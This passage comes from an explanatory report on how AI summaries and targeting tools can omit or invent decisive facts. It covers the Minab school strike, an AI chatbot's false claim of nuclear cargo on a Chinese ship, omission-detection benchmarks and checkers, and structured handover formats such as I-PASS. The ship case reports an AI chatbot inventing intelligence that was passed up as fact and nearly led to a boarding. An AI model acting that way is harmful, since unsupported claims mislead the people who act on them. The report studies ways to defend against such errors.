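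Commanders may also have been warned that the data was old. Three anonymous sources told CNN that senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*). Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

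If the sources are right, the commanders were warned about this part of the problem and set the warning aside. However, the warnings in these accounts concern the age of the data and do not mention a school, and a general warning about a long list gives nobody a reason to recheck one particular building first.

People had at least six years to add the analyst's finding to the database, so the deadline affected only the final checks. Reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to sources cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

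If comparing one target with recent images and public listings takes half an hour, checking the thousand or so targets of the first day would take about 500 hours. That is just under two days for 11 people working around the clock, or three weeks for one person. The real time per target is not public, but staffing matters at this pace. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that draws on a Bloomberg investigation. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike.

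### The dispute over AI's part in Minab

In March 2026, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the people who gather intelligence and build target lists were at fault. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school. The legal forum Just Security reported that investigators were considering human failure, an AI-assisted system or both as possible causes, although officials had called the AI explanation unlikely.

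Much of Albergotti's account describes how the military normally handles such a target, so it is weaker evidence of how this one was handled. But the American military had made comparable mistakes before. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021.

Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, attributed a larger role to AI. Its sources, also anonymous, were involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that the Maven Smart System included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes.

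Some of the staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Erfan's newsletter. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

Both accounts trace the wrong label to records that people maintained, but they disagree over whether relying on Maven removed a check that would have caught the error. Earlier human reviews that didn't rely on Maven had missed it, so a slower process might have missed it too. But if staff thought Maven was checking for outdated data, they had less reason to check themselves. If Palantir is right that Maven wasn't meant to do this, the lack of a warning about the school was almost no evidence that its label was correct.

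David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is compatible with either account, because the person could still have relied heavily on a recommendation. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

None of these accounts describes a language model summarizing the file on the school. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarizes documents inside Maven, so it could have summarized that file, but there is no public evidence that a machine summary dropped the fact. The established problem is outdated targeting data. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is itself a distortion, because the newsletter's text also lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts, and the Pentagon has published no finding.

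The Pentagon's inquiry has been close to publication for months. According to lawmakers cited by Cohen, the investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted an initial version in April. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end," according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July a US official told CNN that the delay was for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In October Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections were on November 3, but the findings were still unpublished on November 26, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

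### A Chinese ship, spring 2026

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026). The article cites four anonymous sources. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

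The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* relays CNN's report that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified data and open sources and generated the false claim that the cargo included parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026).

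The intelligence report looked like any other to commanders, who began preparing to intercept and board the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered that an AI chatbot had produced its contents and misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot made up the conclusion, while The Straits Times writes that it misidentified the material. CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot misread a real item on a manifest or invented an item. Either way, the source did not support the statement about nuclear weapons, which makes it a fabrication. The statement was an answer to a question and not strictly a summary, but the commanders used it like one, without seeing the data behind it.

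The ordinary format hid the claim's source, which would have helped commanders judge how far to trust it. Suppose one in 1,000 suspected ships carries such components, and every ship that does is reported. If analysts wrongly report such cargo on one harmless ship in 10,000, about 91% of the reports are true. If a chatbot makes that mistake on one harmless ship in 100, only about 9% are true. These rates are invented, but they show how two reports that look identical could warrant very different responses. A commander who knew a chatbot had supplied the claim would have had good reason to ask for the manifest before sending aircraft.

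One of CNN's anonymous sources said that the report "almost started a war," but that is one person's judgment about something that didn't happen. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the error was discovered shortly before the planned operation. The accounts do not specify how many hours the commanders had or why anyone checked the report again. A closer review may be routine before a boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, though late. But if one official happened to become suspicious, the same error could easily get through next time.

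### Missing facts and a hidden origin

| | Uruzgan | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in what the commanders received | No mention of the children | School recorded as a military site | Invented nuclear cargo |
| Where the evidence against it was | Drone video | Separate intelligence tool and public sources | Data on the ship's cargo |
| Time available | Three and a half hours | Years, then a rush before the first strikes | Not public |
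| Main public evidence | Official findings | Press reports, many with anonymous sources | Four anonymous sources |

The first two cases involve missing facts. The commander in Uruzgan would have had to ask whether anyone had seen children, but nothing he heard gave him a reason to ask. At Minab, the database entry was outdated, so a reviewer who looked up the building would have found "military facility" and had little reason to check further. The warnings that CNN's sources describe could have prompted a wider check, but they did not point to the school.

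Officials could check the false claim about the ship against the cargo data, which may be why they caught it. Boarding a Chinese ship is also a large and conspicuous operation, and officials have time to reconsider while the boarding teams prepare. A fabrication supporting a routine strike might attract much less attention.

Distrust of AI could have helped commanders only in the case of the ship, and only if they had known a chatbot was involved. It would not have helped in Uruzgan. At Minab, it might have led someone to recheck Maven's recommendation, but they would still have needed more recent information than the database contained. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope software can provide this, for example by comparing targets with public maps.

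These three cases cannot show how often such errors occur. They became public because people died or because someone told reporters, and reports that were accurate, or wrong without consequences, seldom become news. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the war, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The error rate would be below 0.01% only if Minab were the sole mistaken target. No public review has checked the others, and journalists have reported destruction at other civilian sites. CNN's sources said that errors like the one about the ship had happened before, but gave no number.

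The cases also can't show whether AI makes such errors more or less common. Uruzgan shows that people can lose a decisive fact without software, but a comparison would need error rates for similar decisions made with and without AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse if it doesn't assess the effects of operations that involve them.

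By early July, the military had not ordered its usual full intelligence review of the Minab strike, according to Cohen's anonymous sources. A US official disputed that this was a lapse, saying the separate investigation was meant to replace the review.

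## Detecting omissions before a summary is used

After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. Software could similarly check every summary against its source before anyone acts on it.

An automated check finds fabrications more easily than omissions, because it only has to look up each of the summary's statements in the source. To find an omission, it has to go through all forty messages, decide which facts this officer needs tonight, and check whether the summary contains each one. A mistake at any of these steps can cause it to miss that the load limit was left out. The second step has no agreed answer, since even clinicians often disagree about which omissions matter.

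### Whether models notice missing text

The easiest version of the task requires no judgment about importance. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Models gained points for listing missing lines and lost points for listing lines that were still there, up to a perfect score of 100.

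The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes. Models were far better at spotting additions. GPT-4.1 mini scored about 99 at finding lines from *Harry Potter* inserted into the poems, compared with 30 at finding deleted lines. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they might not notice when an officer's summary leaves out a single fact.

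Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because a deletion leaves nothing in the text for the attention mechanism to attend to. When they put a "missing line" marker in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. That fits their explanation, but the markers also showed the model where the gaps were, which was part of the answer.

In a May 2026 rerun of AbsenceBench, an omission-detection benchmark, a model nearly solved two of the three tasks. Wizwand's results page, *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists the rerun's best scores as 98.6 on poems, 100 on numbers and 44.7 on code changes. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) describes a format that lets software rebuild and rerun published benchmarks, and uses AbsenceBench as one of its tests. The rerun used rebuilt test software, so its scores don't show how much models themselves have improved.

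The low score on code comes from false alarms. On average, 3.8 lines were missing from each example and the model listed 13.1, of which 9.3 were wrong. It therefore found almost every missing line but also listed more than twice as many false ones. A second version of the benchmark software produced 26.1 lines per example, so some of the false alarms may come from the software rather than the model.

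Even a perfect score at finding deleted lines would not show that a model can check a summary. An ordinary program can find deleted lines by comparing the two texts, but a summary rewords nearly everything, so there are no identical lines to compare. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on reviewing lists of acceptable answers with no original to compare against. GPT-5.1 was no more likely to find a missing entry than to suggest an unnecessary addition to a complete list, though it did detect entries that didn't belong. Checking a summary is easier in one respect, because the model can read the source.

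### Checking one fact at a time

The usual automatic check gives a second model the source and the summary and asks it to find problems. Fox and colleagues, whose company uses such a checker, tested eight versions of the method on notes of medical consultations. They deleted one fact from some notes and added or altered a statement in others, then recorded how often the checker scored the damaged note below the intact one. Guessing would give 50%. The rates were 79 to 94% for added or altered statements but only 50 to 63% for omissions. Asking the same model eight times instead of once improved the results by about 4 percentage points on average.

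None of the eight checkers could usefully distinguish notes with an omission from complete ones when they had no intact note for comparison. These checkers used a GPT model that answered without reasoning first. One of them did better with a Gemini model, catching about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms.

Breaking the task into smaller questions worked better. In one method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, a second step grades how serious omitting each fact would be, and a third checks whether the note contains it. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent. A cheaper method uses one long prompt to have a reasoning model list the facts and check them itself.

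| | Separate steps | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader receives | the missing fact and its severity | a score |

The rule for raising a flag matters as much as the individual checks. On a subset of the notes, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions. Averaging the same checks into a coverage score caught only 7.6% with equally few false alarms, because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the average.

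Both methods gave far more false alarms on real notes from commercial software. With their original settings, they caught 52% and 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but flagged 22% and 44% of the notes in which reviewers had found no problem. The reviewers may have missed some problems. With a stricter setting, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5% of the others. For comparison, Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

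On 20 of the earlier 920 evenings when the summary mentions no hazard, the messages contained one. If the single prompt performed as well as it did on critical omissions in the test notes, it would flag about 12 of those 20 summaries and 56 of the other 900. For the duty officer, the chance of a hazard would then be about 17% if the summary was flagged and just under 1% if it wasn't.

An officer who can radio the engineers should do so whenever the chance of an omitted hazard is above about 0.4%. It is above that whether or not the summary passes the check, so the checker doesn't change the decision. The checker would have to catch about 83% of omitted hazards for a pass to justify skipping the call. If the officer can't reach the engineers, a pass is just enough to make crossing a better choice than a detour. Fox and colleagues did not measure how long the checks take.

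### Learning what matters from past summaries

These checkers rely on a language model to judge what is important. OmitEHR, the detector that Lin and colleagues built, instead learns this from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The researchers used notes from 5,000 hospital stays, 2.9 million sentences in all, and had GPT-5-mini label whether each sentence's content appeared in the clinician's summary. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels to predict which sentences a clinician would cover.

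For a new stay, this smaller model ranks all the sentences. A language model checks whether the summary covers each of the top 100, and the software shows the reader any that the summary omits. The process costs between 3 and 13 cents and takes 18 to 20 seconds, so it would fit into a decision that allows a few minutes. A version in which a language model rated every sentence took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long.

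False alarms are common but probably tolerable if the list is short. In the evaluation, 44% of the passages that OmitEHR flagged were confirmed by neither of the two clinicians, compared with 67% for the slower version. By that standard, about four in a list of ten flags would be false, and an officer could read all ten in a minute. The number of omissions the detector misses is unknown, because measuring it would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per stay. The detector checks only the 100 highest-ranked sentences, so it misses any omission ranked lower.

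Rare emergencies are a harder test for this method. If no pier had ever cracked, a detector trained on a unit's past summaries might rank the engineers' message low, or it might rank it higher because words such as "limit lowered" had mattered in other cases. Some information that OmitEHR uses, such as how long before the patient's discharge a note was written, would not be available during a live operation. A unit that switches to machine summaries would also stop producing the human summaries that such a detector learns from.

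Another possible measure of a missing fact's importance is its effect on the decision. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) weights each omitted fact by how much it matters to a simulated diagnosis. This measure comes close to the definition of a decisive fact, and it could work for an event that no past summary describes. But the software needs information about which decision the reader faces, and the model that simulates it has to account for why a cracked pier matters to a heavy convoy.

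EmbedKDECheck, introduced by Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, detects omissions without using a large language model. They designed it for places with little computing power, which could include a field headquarters. A small program converts the words of the source and the summary into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. A statistical method for finding outliers then flags parts of the source that are unlike anything in the summary. The researchers tested it on a French dataset validated by medical experts and describe its performance as satisfactory compared with detectors that use GPT models.

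Lin and colleagues point out that this method does not measure importance, so it could flag a remark about the weather as readily as a cracked pier. That causes false alarms, but it also keeps the method from missing an unprecedented event merely because nobody has written about one before. A changed number may be a bigger problem. "Limit 40 tonnes" and "limit 70 tonnes" have almost the same words, so a summary with the old limit might appear to cover the new one.

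### A promised level of coverage

None of these detectors promises how much it will catch. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, offer such a promise for extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the source. Their method works as follows:

1. People mark the important sentences in 100 past documents.
2. A model gives every sentence in those documents a score for importance.
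3. For each document, the software finds the highest cutoff score that would still keep at least 80% of the marked sentences.
4. It sorts the 100 cutoffs and chooses the 20th lowest. For a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above this cutoff.

If the new document resembles the past ones, its own ideal cutoff is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 100. The chance that it falls below the 20th lowest is 20 in 101, or just under 20%. In general, users choose a share β of the important sentences to keep and an acceptable failure rate α, and the method guarantees that

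P(share of important sentences kept ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee held in the experiments. When the researchers instead asked a language model to keep a given share of the important information, it did so for only 55 to 70% of documents, against a target of 80%.

To keep its guarantee, the method has to produce long summaries. With both settings at 80%, it removed only 14 to 49% of the sentences, even with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best models for scoring importance. An officer with forty messages would still have to read at least half of the text. A language model can shorten the summary further, but the guarantee then no longer applies.

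Even a summary that meets the 80% target can omit four of the 20 relevant facts about the bridge, including the load limit. The officer could demand that the summary keep every important sentence on 99% of evenings, but that would require at least 99 marked evenings for calibration and make the summary even longer.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that the new document can be treated as if it were drawn at random from the same source as the past ones. Suppose the 100 past evenings were quiet and tonight is the first night of shelling. The messages may be longer and use different words, and the model may score the important ones lower than usual. Tonight's ideal cutoff could then be below all 100 earlier ones, and the 80% guarantee would no longer hold.

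Adding a few evenings of shelling to the data doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee is an average over all evenings. If shelling occurs on 5% of evenings, the method could fail on every evening with shelling and still stay within its allowed failure rate of 20%.

Bedi and colleagues adapted the idea to summaries that a language model has rewritten. Their system, CARE, leaves the summary unchanged and highlights source sentences that are probably important and missing from it. Their target was for CARE to miss no more than 15% of a document's omissions on average, and it met that target for all five kinds of medical text they tested.

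CARE highlighted 26 to 29% of the source for short texts and 62 to 72% for long ones, which came to 236 sentences in an average discharge record. It still left at least one omission unhighlighted in 56 to 94% of the long documents. With a less compute-intensive coverage check based on embeddings, similar in kind to EmbedKDECheck, in place of the language model's, the system had to highlight 64 to 91% of the source to meet the same target. Cutoffs chosen for one kind of text were also less reliable for another.

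Three clinicians tried CARE in 75 reviews. They pointed out 50% of the omissions without it, while they and the software together pointed out 79% with it. Reviews took 11 minutes either way, which is longer than many officers have. In an automated comparison, the edited summaries had improved by similar amounts with and without CARE, so there is little sign that the extra flags led to better summaries.

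### Two summaries with the same gap

Another way to look for omissions is to compare two summaries of the same source. In the audit that Lee and colleagues designed for financial documents, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each write a summary, with instructions to keep caveats and comparisons. An AI agent looks for points on which the two differ, searches the source for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them. It then picks the summary that covers more and overstates less. It doesn't combine them, because in early trials the agent's edits tended to lose context.

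The audit cost about 3 cents per company filing instead of 2. It reduced decision flips from 31.5% to 19.5%, but most of that reduction came from the instruction to keep caveats, which lowered the rate to 21.2% by itself. In a separate comparison on filings, using the audit to choose between the two summaries led to flips in 20.3% of cases, compared with 22.3% for a random choice, a difference that could be due to chance. On earnings calls, the audit did reliably better than a random choice, with flip rates of 18.5% and 22.2% respectively.

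Because the agent starts from differences between the summaries, it won't notice a fact that both omit. Suppose each summarizer misses 20% of hazards. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time. If they always miss the same ones, the figure is 20%. Between these extremes, with a correlation of ρ between their errors, it is

0.04 + 0.16ρ.

The last column of the table assumes, as before, that the bridge has a hazard on 10% of evenings.

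| Correlation between errors | Both miss a hazard | Chance of a hazard if neither mentions one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.2% |

An officer who can't call the engineers should cross if the chance of a hazard is below 1%. Two summaries that mention no hazard justify crossing only if the correlation between their omissions is below about 0.3, which the officer has no way to know.

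Lee and colleagues' results suggest that models share errors. Across filings and earnings calls, GPT-5.4 mini's summaries flipped about 28% of decisions, and the other summarizers had similar rates. Two summarizers led to the same decision about 75% of the time, compared with at most 60% if their flips were independent. Some documents are probably close calls where any summary can change the decision, so this agreement doesn't prove that the models drop the same facts.

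Running one model twice is likely to help even less, because Trienes and colleagues found that a model keeps largely the same claims each time. A checker can also share errors with the labels used to calibrate it. When Bedi and colleagues added label errors that matched the checker's own mistakes, the share of records with an unflagged fabrication rose to 27% in one set, against a target of 15%.

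Comparing a summary with its source also can't reveal a fact missing from the source. For example, the analyst's finding about the school at Minab never reached the targeting database.

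## Formats and procedures for readers who cannot check

A duty officer with two minutes can't search forty messages for what a summary left out, but the unit can decide beforehand which questions every summary must answer and what the officer must confirm before sending a convoy over a bridge. Hospitals have tested such rules for more than a decade on handovers, the reports clinicians give each other when responsibility for a patient changes. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people briefing people, though a few recent tests used handovers written by language models.

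### The bridge summary as a form

A free-text summary can omit the load limit without leaving a visible gap. A fixed format gives the limit its own line, where the software must enter either the limit or "not stated." The bridge summary might then look like this:

| Question | Answer | Source and time |
|---|---|---|
| Load limit | 40 tonnes | Engineers at the bridge, 22:10 |
| Load limit (conflicting report) | 70 tonnes | Patrol, 15:30 |
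| Damage | Cracked pier | Engineers at the bridge, 22:10 |
| Approach roads | Passable | Patrol, 21:40 |
| Enemy activity near the bridge | Not stated | – |
| Messages not covered | 6 | – |

The convoy's heaviest vehicles weigh 60 tonnes, so the first line is enough reason to stop it. The officer can also see that the higher limit is almost seven hours older than the lower one, and that nobody has reported on enemy activity. In free text, the officer could not have distinguished this lack of reports from a lack of enemy activity at the riverbank.

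The format helps even if the model misses as much as before. Suppose again that the bridge has a hazard on 100 of 1,000 evenings, and that the messages always give a load limit. The model reports the lowered limit on 80 of those 100 evenings. On 17 it misses the message and writes "not stated," and on 3 it gives the old limit of 70 tonnes. The officer now reads "70 tonnes" on 903 evenings, 3 of which have a hazard. The chance of a hazard on those evenings is therefore 0.33%, compared with 2.2% when all 20 misses were silent, and just below the 0.4% at which a radio call becomes worthwhile.

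A fourth wrong entry would raise the chance back above 0.4%, so the benefit depends on the model leaving a line empty when it has no answer, which models often fail to do. GPT-4o's summaries of heart attack calls, which also had fixed headings, sometimes included times that nobody had stated.

A test for the US Military Health System found a similar trade-off. Thota, Alt and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Pro Tips! Best Practices for Generating Clinical Narrative Summaries*, had clinicians judge summaries by eight models in late 2024. A structured prompt, which specified the model's role, task, tone and format, produced an adequate summary 39% of the time, compared with 9% for a vague prompt. The structured prompt was also more likely to introduce fabrications and bias, and none of the models was reliably usable. Because the structured prompt specified more than the format, the effect of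 format alone is unclear.

"Not stated" can also appear too often to be useful. If the messages gave a limit on only half of the 900 sound evenings, the line would read "not stated" on 467 evenings. It would be harmless on 450 of those, so an officer might soon stop calling.

### Choosing the questions in advance

Someone has to decide which lines the form contains. Armed forces already have a procedure for this. A commander lists the facts that staff must report at once, which American doctrine calls the commander's critical information requirements. For a river crossing, the list might include the load limit, damage, the state of the approach roads and enemy activity.

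A list of required items lets people make the hardest judgment, which omissions matter, when they have no deadline. Clinicians often disagree about that, but they agree fairly well on whether a report covers a given item. In *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (Conway, Hada and colleagues, 2026), two nurses independently checked 203 invented handovers against a list that included allergies, infusions and the risk of falls, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75.

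The list adds almost no delay to the decision, though every added line takes time to read. It leaves out whatever its author didn't foresee. A list written for foot patrols would have no line for load limits, and a form with every line filled in could look complete to an officer who had never seen the list questioned. A final line for "anything else that could stop the crossing" is easy to add, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that readers would give it too little weight.

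### Where each line came from

The third column of the form gives each fact's age and origin, so an officer can recognize an outdated limit or notice that three reassuring reports all originated with one patrol. Two-word labels on ten facts would take up 20 words of a 150-word summary, enough to displace another fact or two.

The label is useful only if it is correct, so it is safer for ordinary software to copy it from the message than for a model to write it. *StrokeGuard* (2026), a system for assessing possible strokes before the patient reaches the hospital, does roughly this. It stores the type, source and quality of the evidence with every result, and a fixed template puts them into the handover. A doctor can then distinguish an abnormality seen on video from one based on text answers after the video failed. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) combines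 a system's data with its user's account in one record that shows where each came from. Neither design is evidence that readers make better decisions with such labels.

Keeping conflicting reports on separate lines adds one line per conflict, and it avoids relying on the model to choose between them, which it may do wrongly. For the bridge, the officer can choose easily once both times are visible. Two reports from the same hour would be harder to choose between, and the officer might need to call someone to find out which is right.

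A label can also link to the original message. The officer can then tap "Engineers at the bridge, 22:10" and check that fact in seconds instead of searching through forty messages. This is enough to catch a distorted number, but an omitted fact has no label to tap. Links help with omissions only if "not stated" itself links to the messages most likely to contain the answer.

### Warnings and links that nobody opens

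People in a hurry may ignore these formats and procedures. Chatbot users rarely open references, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had just been told how to recognize a real fire. A general warning such as "this summary may be incomplete" is probably the least useful safeguard, because it appears every time and doesn't suggest any action the officer could take.

The form avoids some of the problem because "not stated" appears where the officer looks for the load limit, with no click needed. But an officer who reads only the top two lines will still miss a gap in the fifth, and filling in a form can become a chore. The review *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* makes the second point about hospital handovers, where the benefit depends on whether staff use the format to communicate uncertainty they can act on or merely fill it in.

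A procedure that involves a second person is harder to skip. In a read-back, the receiver repeats the message and the sender corrects any errors. A read-back of a machine summary can catch an omission only if the listener knows more than the summary says. If the officer reads the summary aloud to a colleague who has seen only the same summary, neither will notice the missing limit. But if the officer tells the engineers, "I am sending 60-tonne vehicles over the bridge now," they will object at once, because they know what the summary left out. The officer doesn't have to suspect a problem first. The method takes one radio call and fails if nobody answers.

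### The I-PASS trials

The best-tested structured handover is I-PASS, developed for hospital doctors. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points, which is a kind of read-back.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a study of nine pediatric residency programs in the United States and Canada. Researchers counted errors for six months, introduced the I-PASS handoff program over the next six, then counted again during the same months a year later. The program included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30%, from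 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before the program.

The study had no simultaneous control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the fall in errors. That is less likely because the hospitals started in three staggered waves and because harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed (3.0 against 2.8 per 100). Healthier patients or better care in general might have reduced that harm too. Still, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

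Later studies consistently find that I-PASS makes handovers more complete, but their results on whether patients benefit conflict. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) followed 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) followed orthopedic handovers for 18 months. Two trials randomized the order in which intensive-care units adopted a version of I-PASS. One took place in six children's units in Argentina. The other is reported in *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* (Parent, LaGrone and Albirair, 2018), and the trade publication Periop Leader gives its figures for communication errors and time.

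| Setting | Design | Handovers | Patients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hospitals | before and after | written handovers with all five parts rose from 10% to 74% | reported harm from handovers down 47% | – |
| Orthopedics | before and after | 8 of 9 elements improved | no significant change | – |
| Argentine intensive care | randomized | more complete | no change in preventable harm | no change |
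| American intensive care | randomized | communication errors down 3% | no improvement | no change |

The 47% is the largest effect and the least reliable. It comes from surveys of the doctors who had just been trained, and six of the researchers hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training. But the study was designed before the company existed, and statisticians with no involvement in the company did the analysis.

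In Argentina, the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both before and after the change. The margin of error allows for a reduction of about a quarter, but a 30% reduction like the one in the first nine hospitals looks unlikely. Neither randomized trial found a benefit for patients, which might suggest that the earlier gains had other causes. But both trials took place in intensive care, where staff watch patients so closely that they may soon rediscover a fact lost at the handover. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Making Healthcare Safer IV* weighed 13 studies and two earlier reviews and concluded, with moderate certainty, that I-PASS probably improves patient outcomes. It had only low certainty about SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), an older format. Almost all the studies came from teaching hospitals.

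Structure can make handovers take longer. *A partially structured postoperative handoff protocol improves communication* covers 165 transfers from the operating room to intensive care. Omissions fell from 4.7 to 3.7 per handover, and they fell further when staff followed more of the steps, but the average handover grew from 4.1 to 8.0 minutes. Preventing one omission is worth about four extra minutes at a bedside, but staff in a command post may not have that time.

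None of these studies tested the format alone. The doctors also had training and feedback and could talk to each other, and the outgoing doctor knew the patient and could answer questions. A machine summary in the same format doesn't come with a colleague like that, so its readers shouldn't expect a 30% reduction in harm.

### When a model fills in the form

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), GPT-4 wrote I-PASS summaries for 50 patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. Emergency clinicians gave the summaries a median rating of 4 out of 5 for quality and usefulness, but raised safety concerns in 6% of cases. In six comments, they noted omitted medications, laboratory results or other essentials. In eight, they disagreed with how GPT-4 had described the patient's stability or similar matters. I-PASS puts illness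 severity first, so GPT-4 had to judge severity, which the record may not state. The summaries date from early 2024, and the doctors who would have received them were not asked for their views.

That result fits the earlier finding that GPT-written emergency handovers scored slightly below physicians' for safety. Newer deployments have produced little evidence about omissions. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in several Taiwanese hospitals. Nurses must still review and revise its drafts, and the paper leaves comparing the drafts with the final versions to future work. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent LLM-assisted structured handoffs for inpatient hospitalists* is a randomized trial with about 90 doctors. It aims to reduce writing time and exhaustion, so it may reveal little about what the drafts leave out.

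Models may be more useful for checking spoken handovers. In Conway and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 identified which checklist items a handover had covered with a score of 0.85, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It scored 0.84 at finding open admissions of ignorance, such as "I don't know his allergies," but these were rare, and the true score could be as low as 0.63. It scored 0.41 on vaguer uncertainty, such as "he should be going to theatre soon." The nurses hardly agreed on what counted as such uncertainty (kappa 0.12), so the low score is partly due to an unclear category. Software like this could prompt the speaker about a missing item while both people are still in the room. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) trains small models to find missing items in written SBAR notes, but those notes were invented too.

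### Checks before an irreversible step

An officer who trusts the summaries too much will see no reason to call the engineers. A rule can require a check before certain actions, whether or not the officer suspects an error. Under such a rule, someone must confirm the decisive facts from a source other than the summary before a convoy crosses, a strike goes ahead or a team boards a ship.

*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes mandatory human verification of lethal actions, especially those likely to kill noncombatants. The word "likely" is a problem because a check that depended on expected civilian deaths might never have started at Minab, where the database listed the school as a military site. A rule requiring verification of every strike on a building would have covered it.

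What people do during the check matters as much as when it happens. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. A person who rereads the same record before approving a target adds no information to the decision.

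Following such a rule takes time and staff, and both were short in the rush before the first strikes on Iran. It also needs an exception for cases in which waiting would do more harm than acting, and under pressure many cases may seem to qualify. If commanders had to record each exception, someone could at least count them later.

### Military rules and the argument for speed

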